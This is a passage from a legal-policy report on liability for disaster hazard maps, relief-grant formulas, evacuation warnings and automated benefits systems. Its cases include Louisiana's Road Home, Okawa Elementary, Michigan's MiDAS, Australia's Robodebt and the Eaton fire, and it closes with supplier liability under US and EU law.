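A hazard map can determine whether a family may rebuild. Flood maps often draw the line at a 1% chance of flooding a year, which gives a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. A house just outside the line, at 0.9% a year, has a 24% chance. If a family on the line has to leave and a family just outside it can stay, a tiny difference in risk leads to a very large difference in outcome. The uncertainty in the map is often bigger than that difference in risk. A fair scheme would let families near the line ask for a measurement of their own plot, or help them raise their houses.

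Software that compares protecting homes with clearing them can bring house prices into a decision about safety. Suppose two streets have 40 houses each, a levee for either street would cost $6 million, and without one a flood will eventually destroy every house. Houses are worth $180,000 each on the first street and $70,000 each on the second, or $7.2 million and $2.8 million in total. A program that compares the cost of a levee with the value of the houses will recommend protecting the first street and clearing the second. If it instead counted the cost of rehousing each family, at $200,000, the total would be $8 million for each street, and it would recommend a levee for both.

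The best-known legal dispute over such a map arose in New Zealand, and that map was based on engineers' assessments, not AI. After the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, the government marked about 8,000 properties in and around Christchurch as a "red zone". It offered insured owners the full official valuation from 2007, but uninsured owners only half the value of their land and nothing for the house. In *Quake Outcasts* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government should have used the statutory planning process, which gave the public a say, and had not lawfully decided what to offer the uninsured. The same objection would apply to a zone drawn by a model, because the fault lay in how the government used the map.

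A forecast of disaster does not always bring help. *U.S. Disaster Displacement in the Era of Climate Change* (Perls, 2020) describes Newtok, an Alaskan village that army engineers predicted in 2004 would be a "complete loss in 10 to 15 years" because of erosion. In 2017 President Obama refused the disaster declaration that the village had sought to help pay for its move. US disaster law covers sudden events and drought, so the villagers could not get this money for gradual, predicted erosion.

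### People missing from the records

A program that matches damaged buildings to a land register will find the registered owners but miss tenants, families who inherited a house without updating the register, and people who built without permission. Rosa, whose relief application failed because the register still named her grandmother, would have the same trouble with a buyout. The resettlement scheme might send the offer to her dead grandmother and record that the owner had not replied.

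People without a deed can cite *Doğan* in Europe, because the court looked at how the villagers lived. A government could do the same using electricity bills, school records or neighbours' statements. The Guiding Principles and the Kampala Convention require states to replace documents people lost when they fled, without unreasonable conditions such as having to go home to collect them. An online form that rejects any claim without a deed would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

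Tenants need a separate rule because compensation based only on the value of the building goes entirely to the landlord, while the tenant has to find somewhere else to live, often at a higher rent. Principle 7 requires proper accommodation for displaced people "to the greatest practicable extent", whether or not they owned their homes.

### Registers of damage

Satellite images can show which buildings a flood or shell destroyed, including in places that inspectors cannot reach. They are less useful for individual claims. If fire has gutted 12 flats in a block of 60, a register that lists only whole buildings will record a loss for all 60 households or for none. Images also cannot show who lived in each flat.

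Two registers cover damage from the war in Ukraine. The national Register of Damaged and Destroyed Property, in use since 2022, holds reports from local commissions that survey the damage, according to Babel's *14 new categories will appear in the International Register of Damage*. The international Register of Damage for Ukraine, set up through the Council of Europe, records claims for compensation for Russia's war. It opened to claims in April 2024 and had received almost 190,000 by about September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine opens new categories of claims for compensation*. The categories include involuntary displacement and damage to housing.

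Entry in the international register does not bring payment. A future claims commission will assess the claims and set the amounts, which Russia would then have to pay. Nothing yet suggests that it will do so willingly. In December 2025, states signed the convention creating the commission, according to Interfax-Ukraine, and Ukraine's parliament ratified it in April 2026. For now, the register is mainly useful for preserving evidence while owners still have it.

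Claimants can file only through the government's online portal, Diia, according to the Register of Damage for Ukraine. This makes claiming easy for families abroad but harder for elderly people without smartphones, and the people with the heaviest losses may be among the least able to use the portal. The state can also claim for its own spending on evacuation, temporary housing and compensation for destroyed homes, according to the President of Ukraine's *International Register of Damage Caused by the Aggression of the Russian Federation* (2026). The commission will therefore have to match records carefully, or Russia could be charged twice for the same flat, by the owner and by the state that has already compensated the owner.

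### The Road Home formula

Louisiana's Road Home programme, which involved no AI, shows how much harm a simple formula can do even with accurate data. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita destroyed or severely damaged about 123,000 owner-occupied homes in the state in 2005. By March 2011 the programme had paid almost $8 billion to 117,744 homeowners for rebuilding, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* (D.C. Circuit, 2011).

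The state started with the cost of repairs or the house's value before the storm, whichever was lower. It subtracted any insurance money and FEMA grants, and took off a further 30% if the owner had no insurance. No grant could exceed $150,000. The table shows this calculation for two houses that would each cost $100,000 to repair.

| | House valued at $180,000 | House valued at $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
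| Grant before deductions | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Grant if insurance paid $40,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Repairs left for the owner to pay | $0 | $30,000 |
| Grant if the owner had no insurance | $70,000 | $49,000 |
| Repairs left for the owner to pay | $30,000 | $51,000 |

Roofs and walls cost about the same in both neighbourhoods, so the owner of the cheaper house had to find more money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* describes an extreme case in which a house that would cost over $150,000 to rebuild was valued by officials at $1,400.

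Better valuations could correct some grants. Charles and Cynthia Heisser received $32,000 at first and about $83,500 after they appealed and the state raised its valuation of their house from $83,000 to $135,000, ProPublica reports. They still had only 70% of the estimated repair cost, and moved back in 13 years after the storm. A perfect valuation model would not have solved their problem, because the formula capped each owner's grant at the price of the house.

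Officials set the limit because they did not want to pay anyone more than a house had been worth. ProPublica's *Why Louisiana Road Home Program Based Grants on Home Values* traces the rule to negotiations in which Congress and the White House worried about spending and corruption in Louisiana. But the effect was predictable from the 2000 census, in which about 93% of Black-owned homes in New Orleans were worth less than $150,000, compared with 55% of white-owned ones. The state could have tested the formula on those figures before it paid anyone.

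### The lawsuit and the settlement

In November 2008, two fair housing organisations and five Black homeowners sued the state agency and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). They argued that the formula broke the Fair Housing Act because it hurt Black owners more, regardless of intent. A 2008 study by the nonprofit PolicyLink found that Black recipients were on average $39,082 short of their rebuilding costs, and white recipients $30,863.

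In June 2010 federal judge Henry Kennedy found that the plaintiffs could probably establish a prima facie case of discrimination, but that the state's immunity prevented him from ordering it to recalculate grants it had already paid. He then barred the state from using house values to calculate future grants. This helped few people, because only 141 Black applicants in New Orleans were still waiting for a first grant and did not qualify for the extra money for low earners.

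The appeals court reversed that order in April 2011, finding that the discrimination claim lacked merit. Since 2009 the state had offered low-income owners extra grants up to the full repair cost, within the $150,000 limit. The judges thought this gave those owners what the lawsuit sought. More than a decade later, ProPublica and two Louisiana news organisations analysed nearly 92,000 grants and concluded that the court was wrong. The extra grants had raised the share of damage covered in poorer, mostly non-white parts of New Orleans from about 51% to about 70%, which was still less than in the poorest white areas. Across the city, owners in the poorest areas had to cover 30% of their costs, compared with 20% in the richest areas.

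The parties settled in July 2011 without either side admitting anything. The state set aside up to $62 million for owners who still could not live in their homes, about 1,300 of them according to HUD's *Approximately 1,300 homeowners in four parishes to receive $62 million* (2011). ProPublica found that fewer than 500 people received money. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the settlement left out about 5,000 households, including two plaintiffs who had already moved back at their own expense. One of them, Almarie Ford, had $297,000 of damage and received a Road Home grant of $3,468.

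The programme also affected where people settled. Owners could sell their damaged house to the state instead of rebuilding, but lost 40% of its value if they left Louisiana. Principle 28 of the Guiding Principles would let displaced people choose freely between going home and settling elsewhere, but it does not bind the United States. Three years after Katrina, 54% of Black evacuees had returned to their home counties, compared with 82% of white evacuees, according to Perls. Road Home cannot explain the whole difference, because Black residents were also more likely to have lived in the areas that flooded. Brookings (2025) finds that the programme added to the vacant and abandoned properties in New Orleans. Federal rules no longer let states compensate homeowners for their losses in this way, and HUD now prefers programmes that guide owners through repairs.

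## Civil claims against the state

State immunity stopped a judge from ordering Louisiana to recalculate old Road Home grants, and it defeats many claims over deaths in disasters. A bereaved family that overcomes immunity still has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Judges often decide immunity first, because it can end a case before the state has to hand over any documents.

No court appears to have ruled on an evacuation order that AI recommended, or on an AI system's failure to raise an alarm. The decided cases concern officials' own judgement, a hazard map and programs that followed fixed rules, so they can be applied to AI only by analogy.

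### Duty

In England, a private person usually has no legal duty to rescue a stranger, and judges apply the same principle to the emergency services. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a driver who had skidded on black ice warned the police about the road. Officers put up a warning sign, cleared the debris and took the sign away when they left. Soon afterwards, Malcolm Tindall died there in a head-on crash. The UK Supreme Court held that the police had owed him no duty because they left the road no more dangerous than they had found it.

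There are exceptions. A public body owes a duty if it makes matters worse, as a fire officer did by turning off a burning building's sprinklers in *Capital & Counties v Hampshire* (1997). It also owes a duty if it accepts responsibility for a particular person. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the London Ambulance Service told a doctor that an ambulance was coming for a woman with severe asthma, then took 40 minutes to arrive. The service was liable because the doctor would otherwise have arranged for someone to drive her to hospital.

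In the earlier example of the river authority's missed alarm, an English court would probably find no duty of care in negligence. The widow would have a stronger claim if her husband had phoned and been told that a van was on its way. Her claim would fall between these two if an app had told him "no action needed in your street" while its flood model was offline. She could argue that the message left him worse off than no message would have, because it persuaded him to stay. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Darnley v Croydon* (2018), where a hospital receptionist gave a patient with a head injury a misleading waiting time and he went home.

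The judges in *Tindall* also recognised that a public body may be liable if it knowingly deters someone else who would have helped. This could apply to a council that tells its volunteer flood wardens to stand down because software will send the warnings.

Many American states reach similar results by treating the duty to warn as owed to the public at large, with an exception for people who relied on a specific promise. A British family can also sue under the Human Rights Act for a breach of the right to life, without having to show a duty of care in negligence.

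### Breach: the school outside the hazard zone

Japan's State Redress Act requires a public body to pay compensation when an official, while exercising public authority, unlawfully harms someone, whether intentionally or through negligence. Its best-known disaster case concerns Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, which stood beside a river about four kilometres from the sea. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, teachers kept the pupils in the playground for about 45 minutes, although there was a hill behind the school. The tsunami killed 74 pupils and ten members of staff.

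The families of 23 pupils sued the city and the prefecture. In 2016 the Sendai District Court ruled for them because the teachers did not evacuate to the hill in the last few minutes, even after a city loudspeaker van had warned that the tsunami was coming inland. In 2018 the Sendai High Court went further and found negligence well before the earthquake. The city's hazard map put the school outside the expected tsunami zone, and the school's emergency manual told staff to go to nearby vacant land or a park, without naming one. The judges held that the school and the education board should have doubted the map because the school was so close to the river, and should have corrected the manual by the end of April 2010. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2019, leaving in place an award of about ¥1.44 billion, or about ¥63 million for each child.

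A hazard map is a prediction, so the reasoning extends fairly naturally to software. A town could not defend itself simply by showing that its model rated the school as low risk if local facts gave it reason to check. But a teacher who can see that a river runs past the edge of a map can't see that a model's training data included no large floods, so the duty to check would fall more naturally on the education board, which can ask the supplier for test results. The High Court also placed the duty in the months before the disaster, when there was time to check, so the ruling does not require a duty officer to audit a model during the disaster.

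Either the claimant or the state could use an AI system's recommendation during an emergency as evidence. An officer who ignored a correct recommendation would have to explain why, while one who followed a wrong recommendation would probably be negligent only if a reasonable officer would have noticed the error. Experiments on human oversight suggest that many officers would miss it.

### Causation and loss

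Claimants who prove negligence can still lose if the damage would have happened anyway. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, a shipping channel that the US Army Corps of Engineers had dug near New Orleans made the flooding worse. The trial judge found that the Corps's negligent maintenance of the channel had caused a levee to fail and destroyed many homes. But according to the appeal judgment, *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (Smith, 2012), water from a different breach had destroyed the Franz family's house before this water arrived. Another couple, the Robinsons, said the neglect had added six feet of water to the six feet they would have had anyway.

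Suppose ten people die in a flood, and experts agree that an evacuation order two hours earlier would have saved seven of them but cannot identify which seven. Where claimants must show that the delay more likely than not caused the death, all ten families can win, because each victim would have had a 70% chance of surviving. The state then pays for ten deaths after causing seven. If the earlier order would have saved only four, all ten families lose. A simulation that moves the estimate from 45% to 55% would therefore change the outcome of every claim, and lawyers would fight over its assumptions, such as how many people obey a phone alert at 3 a.m.

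Compensation for a death also often depends largely on the income the family has lost, and disasters tend to kill older people. The average age of those who died in the Eaton fire near Los Angeles in January 2025 was 77, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Investigation into Eaton Fire Emergency Response*. A government that considered only its likely legal bill would therefore have the least reason to improve warnings for older residents, who need them most.

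False alarms rarely lead to compensation. A café that loses a weekend's trade because of a needless evacuation order has lost only money, and common law courts generally do not award damages in negligence for financial loss unless there was also injury or damage to property.

### Immunity in the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence as if it were a private person. Its main exception covers a "discretionary function or duty", even if the official abused the discretion. Courts use a two-step test to decide whether the exception applies:

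1. **Did the official have a choice?** If a statute, regulation or policy told the official exactly what to do, there was no discretion and the exception does not apply.
2. **Was it the kind of choice that involves public policy?** The official need not have weighed any policy. The decision only has to be "susceptible to policy analysis", for example because it involved balancing safety against cost.

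The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, has its own discretionary function exception, worded almost the same as the one in the Federal Tort Claims Act. King (2009), in *Freeman v. United States*, applied it to claims over three deaths after Katrina. Ethel Freeman's son took her from her flooded house in a borrowed boat. Police sent them to the New Orleans Convention Center and told them a bus would come. There was no food, water or medical help, and she died the next day. Clementine Eleby, who was bedridden, also died there, after the crew of one rescue boat offered to take her family only if they left her behind. A helicopter took John DeLuca to a motorway junction, where he waited three days before collapsing, and he died at the airport.

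The families relied on the National Response Plan, under which medical support "is required" at evacuation points. King held that this phrase described what people need in an emergency and did not tell any official what to do. The families also argued that the homeland security secretary had missed a 120-day deadline for arranging the rapid deployment of supplies, but King treated the deadline as a goal. On the second step, she held that the exception protects decisions about when, where and how to allocate scarce resources in an emergency. In *Davis v. United States*, the same appeals court quoted that passage when it dismissed a claim over a failed rescue.

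The court in King also refused to let the families demand government documents first, reasoning that any binding instruction would already be public. This argument is less convincing for software, because a program's threshold may exist only in a settings file, and a family might not learn that the agency had a firm rule until they saw the file.

The canal litigation tested whether the exception covers decisions based on faulty science. The Corps had delayed protecting the channel's banks partly because it overestimated the cost, and the channel had eroded to about three times its intended width. In March 2012 the appeals court ruled for some of the flooded residents. Legal Planet's *Court to Feds* (2012) explained that the judges had treated the delay as a result of careless science, not policy. Six months later the judges withdrew that opinion and ruled for the government. Smith's replacement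 opinion accepted that a decision is not immune if it depends only on scientific principles, but held that the Corps' delay also involved questions of cost and feasibility. The Corps' actual reasons, some of them unknown, did not affect its immunity.

An AI system might fit the scientific category better than the canal did. If a programming error made a forecast model read a broken river gauge as zero, it is hard to see what public policy the error could have served. The decisions to buy the model and to set its threshold at 40% would almost certainly be immune. A federal claim over a missed alarm would therefore be stronger if it was based on a specific technical error, though the government is generally not liable under the Act for independent contractors' errors.

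Smith also cited *Spotts v. United States* (2010), which is probably the closest precedent on evacuation. Officials had decided not to evacuate a federal prison in Texas after Hurricane Rita damaged it, and the court held the decision immune because it involved health, safety and money.

A second immunity comes from the Flood Control Act of 1928, which rules out liability for damage from floods. Smith read this as covering only water released by flood-control activity. The Act would protect a federal program that opened a dam's gates to relieve a flood, even if it opened the wrong ones, but not a program that opened them to generate electricity.

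Most evacuation orders come from states, counties and cities, which have their own immunities. California's Emergency Services Act protects discretionary decisions much as federal law does, and other statutes shield police and firefighting services. The immunity in Hawaii's emergency law does not cover gross negligence or recklessness. After the Lahaina fire of 2023, when officials did not sound the outdoor sirens, Hawaii agreed to pay about $800 million towards a settlement of roughly $4 billion with the victims.

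### Do vague protocols protect agencies?

If a written rule removes discretion, an agency could lose its immunity by adopting a rule to evacuate at a given score. Agencies would then be safer legally if they wrote nothing precise. The table applies the federal immunity test to different protocols in a hypothetical case where a program scores the danger to a zone at 45 out of 100, the officer does not order an evacuation and five people die. No court has ruled on such a case.

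| What the protocol says | What went wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate at 40 or above | The officer ignored the rule | Not immune, since the officer had no choice |
| Evacuate at 50 or above | The threshold was too high | Immune, since setting the threshold was a policy choice |
| Take the score into account | The officer judged badly | Immune |
| Evacuate at 40 unless the commander decides otherwise | The commander judged badly | Probably immune |
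| Evacuate at 40 or above | A software fault displayed 30 instead of 45 | Arguable, since the fault may be purely technical |

Agencies have an incentive to avoid clear, cautious rules, because the agency with the clearest and most cautious rule is the easiest to sue, while one that told its staff to use their judgement is safe from such claims.

A firm rule exposes the agency to liability only when staff break it. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court explained that an official who obeys a mandatory policy is protected because obeying it carries out the policy. An agency that sets a threshold and follows it is therefore as well protected as one that sets none, and probably better, since nobody can accuse its officers of deciding badly. If staff do break the rule, claimants must still find a duty in state law, and an internal protocol may be only evidence of negligence.

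The argument is very weak in California, where a public body can be liable for failing to perform a mandatory duty only if an "enactment", such as a statute, ordinance or formal regulation, imposes that duty. A threshold in a county's software manual would not normally count as an enactment, so writing down a threshold adds little to the county's risk of liability.

Rules about testing software are different from rules about when to evacuate. In the canal case, the Corps had broken federal law by failing to report properly on the channel's environmental effects. Smith held that the Corps kept its immunity because the law required a report, not any particular decision about the channel. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed a claim that regulators had licensed a polio vaccine without legally required test data. A rule that forbids officials to use an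 untested evacuation model would be more like the vaccine rule. The federal AI memorandum described earlier comes close to that for high-impact systems, though its waivers leave officials some discretion.

Okawa supports the opposite incentive, because the Japanese court treated the school manual's vagueness about where to go as part of the negligence. An American agency with the same manual might have cited that vagueness as evidence that its staff had discretion. A legislature could bring the American rule closer to the Japanese one by giving immunity only to agencies that publish a tested protocol and keep records of each decision.

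### When the computer takes the money

Claims over automated errors in benefits have gone better than claims over missed warnings. Claimants in benefits cases do not have to show what would have happened if the state had acted, because it did act, and their loss is a documented sum of money.

Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, its fraud-detection system, in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' answers with employers' records and sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over several months, so that someone who had worked in January appeared to have worked in March too. It then sent an online questionnaire with ten days to reply, often to an account the person no longer checked. Claimants who did not reply could be found to have committed fraud and made to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times their value. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

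The 93% error rate mentioned earlier comes from the agency's review of about 22,000 findings that the program had made alone. In a wider review of about 40,000 automated findings, 85% were wrong. Where a person had some part in the finding, the error rate was much lower, but at 44% it still suggests that human oversight was not a reliable safeguard.

Three claimants, led by Grant Bauserman, sued Michigan in 2015. The state first argued that they had missed the six-month deadline for giving notice of a claim. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that time had started to run when the state took their money, not when it accused them, so two of the three could proceed. In 2022 the court decided by four votes to three that people could sue the state for damages for breaching the due process guarantee in Michigan's constitution, and that an immunity created by the legislature could not block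 such a claim. The dissenters would have left it to the legislature to create a remedy. The state settled for $20 million that October, on top of about $21 million it had already refunded. A separate suit, *Cahoo v. SAS*, concerns the companies behind the software.

*Bauserman* binds only Michigan, but it would be a close precedent if a relief agency's software decided that a family had been overpaid after a hurricane and the agency seized the family's tax refund. It would be less help to a family refused a grant, because the family would first have to show that it had a right to the money. The evacuees in *ACORN v. FEMA* won explanations and, in many cases, rent payments, but no damages.

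Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made the averaging mistake on a much larger scale. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose Mia earned A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 16, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme would average her A$26,000 over the year and treat her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, it would demand A$425 for each of the 16 fortnights, or A$6,800 in total. Mia would have to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing.

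In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and a class action settled the next year. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million more. Murphy saw difficulties in the claim that officials owed the recipients a duty of care, and the evidence did not then show that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

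A royal commission later heard that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. The claimants went back to court and alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that an official knowingly or recklessly abused a power and harmed someone. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or about A$1,100 for each person affected. This was more than four times the first payment, although the debts and software were the same. The main difference was evidence of what officials had known, which the claimants could not get until the commission used its legal powers to obtain the files.

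Consequences for individuals have been lighter. In its 2023 report the commission criticised several ministers and officials and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when the scheme was proposed, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In 2024 the public service regulator found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could fine or demote only the current officials. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

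### The Eaton fire

The Eaton fire started at 6:18 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the hills above Altadena, an unincorporated town run by Los Angeles County. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Lake Avenue divides the town. The east side is whiter and richer. The west side became one of the area's first middle-class Black neighbourhoods in the 1960s, partly because discriminatory lending kept Black buyers out of the east.

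Eastern Altadena received an evacuation order within an hour. Residents west of Lake Avenue received no warning, and their first evacuation order came at about 3:25 a.m., nine hours after the fire began, although people there had been calling for hours to report smoke and flames. Some western areas waited until almost 6 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *California launches civil rights probe into botched evacuations in historically Black Altadena* (2026). All but one of the 19 deaths were in west Altadena.

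The county's outside review partly blamed a lack of resources. The emergency management office had 37 people for a county of 10 million, and only four had a working knowledge of the month-old alert software, according to Firehouse's *Los Angeles County Fire, Sheriff's Departments Sued by Power Company*. The reviewers identified moments when fire officials could have ordered the west side to leave, but did not explain why the officials hadn't. County officials later criticised the review for leaving key questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Pacific Palisades in spotlight, Altadena fights for attention, post-fire justice* (2026).

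In October 2026, a 724-page report from a state-commissioned investigation confirmed failures to plan and communicate, according to MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026). The state auditor added details on 1 December 2026, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026). Nine zones in west Altadena got phone alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or already burning there. In one case, the fire department took more than 40 minutes to confirm the fire's location, and the alert went out more than an hour after the department first learned of the threat. The auditors could not say whether human or system errors caused the late alerts.

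Phones in one zone in the middle of Altadena never received the evacuation order, even though the county had listed the zone for evacuation. The county blamed a system issue and said residents could have found the order on social media or in the Watch Duty app. Immunity for discretionary decisions fits this failure least well, because officials had decided to evacuate the zone and a fault that stopped the message would not have been anyone's choice. None of the reviews or lawsuits described here involves an AI recommendation.

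More than 10,000 people are suing the power company Southern California Edison, whose equipment they blame for starting the fire. The county is suing Edison too. In January 2026 Edison sued the county in return, arguing that timely alerts would have saved most of the people who died and that the county and other agencies should share any damages.

At a hearing in May, Judge Laura Seigle repeatedly asked whether Edison had identified any mandatory duty that the county had broken, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge signals skepticism toward Edison bid to spread Eaton Fire liability* (2026). On 30 June she held that state law protected the sheriff's department and the emergency management office from Edison's claim over late warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Gets Mixed Rulings on Bid to Spread Blame for LA Wildfire* (2026). But Edison may still pursue its claim that the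 county let dangerous brush build up near the town.

The state auditor's findings would not obviously have changed the ruling. For example, the county did not interrupt television and radio broadcasts with the evacuation orders, but state guidelines only recommend doing so, and King held in *Freeman* that this kind of wording is too weak to create a duty.

Time limits also make claims difficult. In California, people normally have six months to file a claim against a public body over a death, and the county's review came out more than eight months after the fire. A family that waited for the review would have missed the deadline unless it obtained an extension.

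Families therefore sue whoever they can. Edison is the obvious target, because California law makes utilities automatically liable for property damage when their equipment starts a fire. In August 2026 Seigle tentatively refused to apply that rule against Edison without a trial, even though a county fire report had just traced the fire to one of Edison's disused lines, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Judge Balks at Holding Utility Liable for LA Wildfire* (2026). The first test trial is due in January 2027. Some families have also sued Genasys, the county's alert supplier, which does not automatically share the county's immunity.

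Victims of the Palisades fire, which began the same day, have made more progress in suing public bodies. An appeals court refused to stop their suit against the city and the state, so both sides must now exchange documents, according to Straight Arrow News' *We’ll soon learn a lot more about LA leaders’ actions*. Evidence about Altadena may instead come from an employment case. In *Emergency manager sues LA County, alleging retaliation over Eaton Fire whistleblower complaints*, Stone (2026) reports that a county emergency manager alleges retaliation for complaints that a colleague slept on the job during the Eaton fire.

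In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a civil rights investigation into whether the emergency response in west Altadena involved discrimination by race, age or disability. Residents had spent a year campaigning for one, partly because the attorney general can compel people to produce evidence. Bonta said it would focus first on the county fire department and that he believed it was the first of its kind in the state.

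The investigators are relying on disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent and was also the theory behind the Road Home lawsuit. The federal government stopped using the theory in 2025, but Bonta's case rests on state law. The county says no earlier review found bias in its response. A large difference between the two sides of Lake Avenue would not be enough to show that the county's practices were the cause, because the wind and the path of the fire also differed. The investigators would have to separate those causes from the county's own practices, such as where it sent its fire engines and how it decided which reports to confirm first. If a county used software to recommend evacuation orders, investigators could run the same fire through it with the two neighbourhoods swapped. They cannot run that test when the only evidence is a commander's memory.

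California's immunity statutes protect public bodies from paying damages but not from orders to change their conduct, so they should not block this route. The remedy would be limited to such changes and would not compensate the families. *Climate Justice Moves to States With California's Fire Probe* (Spoto, 2026) reports that Bonta expects any finding of a violation to lead to new policies, practices and training. The California Department of Justice said at the outset that it would give no updates during the investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any findings by early December 2026.

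## Claims against suppliers

A supplier does not automatically share the government's immunity, so it may be the only defendant a family can sue after a disaster. Injured people can sue for negligence or over a defective product, and in the United States they can sometimes bring constitutional claims against a supplier that does the state's work. The agency that bought the software can sue the supplier for breach of contract. No court appears to have held a supplier liable for an AI system's evacuation or relief recommendation. The decided cases concern welfare processing, aircraft charts, helicopters and a fraud-detection program that followed fixed rules.

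### The agency's contract claim

The agency has the simplest claim because the contract defines what the supplier promised. In 2006 Indiana hired IBM to automate welfare applications under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract, then cancelled it in 2009 after complaints about delays and errors. A trial judge ruled for IBM, but the state won on appeal, and by 2019 the courts had awarded it about $78 million. None of that money compensated families who had wrongly lost benefits, because they were not parties to the contract.

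An agency may also prefer not to sue. It needs the supplier to keep the system running, and a trial would expose its own mistakes.

### Negligence and defective products in the United States

A family suing a supplier for negligence has to show that the supplier owed it a duty. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), a case over Michigan's fraud-detection system, MiDAS, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited the general rule that a supplier owes a duty to people it should expect the product's probable use to endanger. Residents of an evacuation zone fit that description. But the rule concerns physical harm, and the people accused of fraud through MiDAS had mainly lost money. Judge David Lawson dismissed their negligence and warranty claims and let only constitutional claims continue.

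Product liability claims can be easier for a family to prove because they often require proof of a defect but not of carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The closest precedent may be *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), about a cargo plane that hit a mountain in Alaska. The crew were using a landing chart that the company Jeppesen had drawn from a faulty federal procedure. The appeals court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen even though the error was the government's, partly because Jeppesen could have detected it and asked for a correction.

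Six years later the same appeals court held that an encyclopedia of mushrooms was not a product, although two readers had relied on it and needed liver transplants. The judges compared charts to a compass and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. An evacuation model that calculates a route resembles a chart more than a book, but a chatbot that answers questions about flood safety is harder to classify.

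### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product for liability purposes. According to Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, this includes stand-alone programs, AI systems and software used over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

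The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only those placed on the market "after 9 December", so products launched on that day fell under neither the old rules nor the new ones until a correction in May 2026. Software on sale before 9 December stays under the 1985 directive, but if a supplier later sells a substantially modified version, a court would probably treat it as new.

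Only natural persons, or those who have taken over their claims, such as insurers, can claim. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A family can claim if a relative drowned after a missed alarm. A family wrongly refused help by a relief program has lost only money, so it cannot claim unless the refusal caused a recognised illness. A refugee whom an algorithm sent to a region with fewer jobs has no claim either.

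A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. This would help a family whose smoke alarm did not sound, and evacuation software looks similar. The supplier would reply that its software only informs officials, and that a flood does not show a malfunction if the forecast gave it a 30% chance. A better model released later does not prove that the old one was defective.

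The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides help with each step:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claim is plausible, the court must order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the supplier withholds it, the court presumes a defect.
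- **Broken safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could count once they apply, though they may never cover evacuation software.
- **Obvious malfunction.** A program that sent residents towards the fire in ordinary use would probably qualify.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

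The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the supplier's control. This test is objective, so a supplier cannot use the defence merely because it never looked for the defect. Member states may remove the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

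The directive probably does not cover an agency that develops its own model. It treats a body that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, but it applies only to commercial activity.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its 1989 Product Liability Act. If a state misses the deadline, a family generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The family can ask the court to read existing law in line with the directive, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

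A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. A family that sues an agency for misusing software that works properly can therefore rely on neither text.

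### Built to the government's specification

A supplier to the US federal government has a further defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

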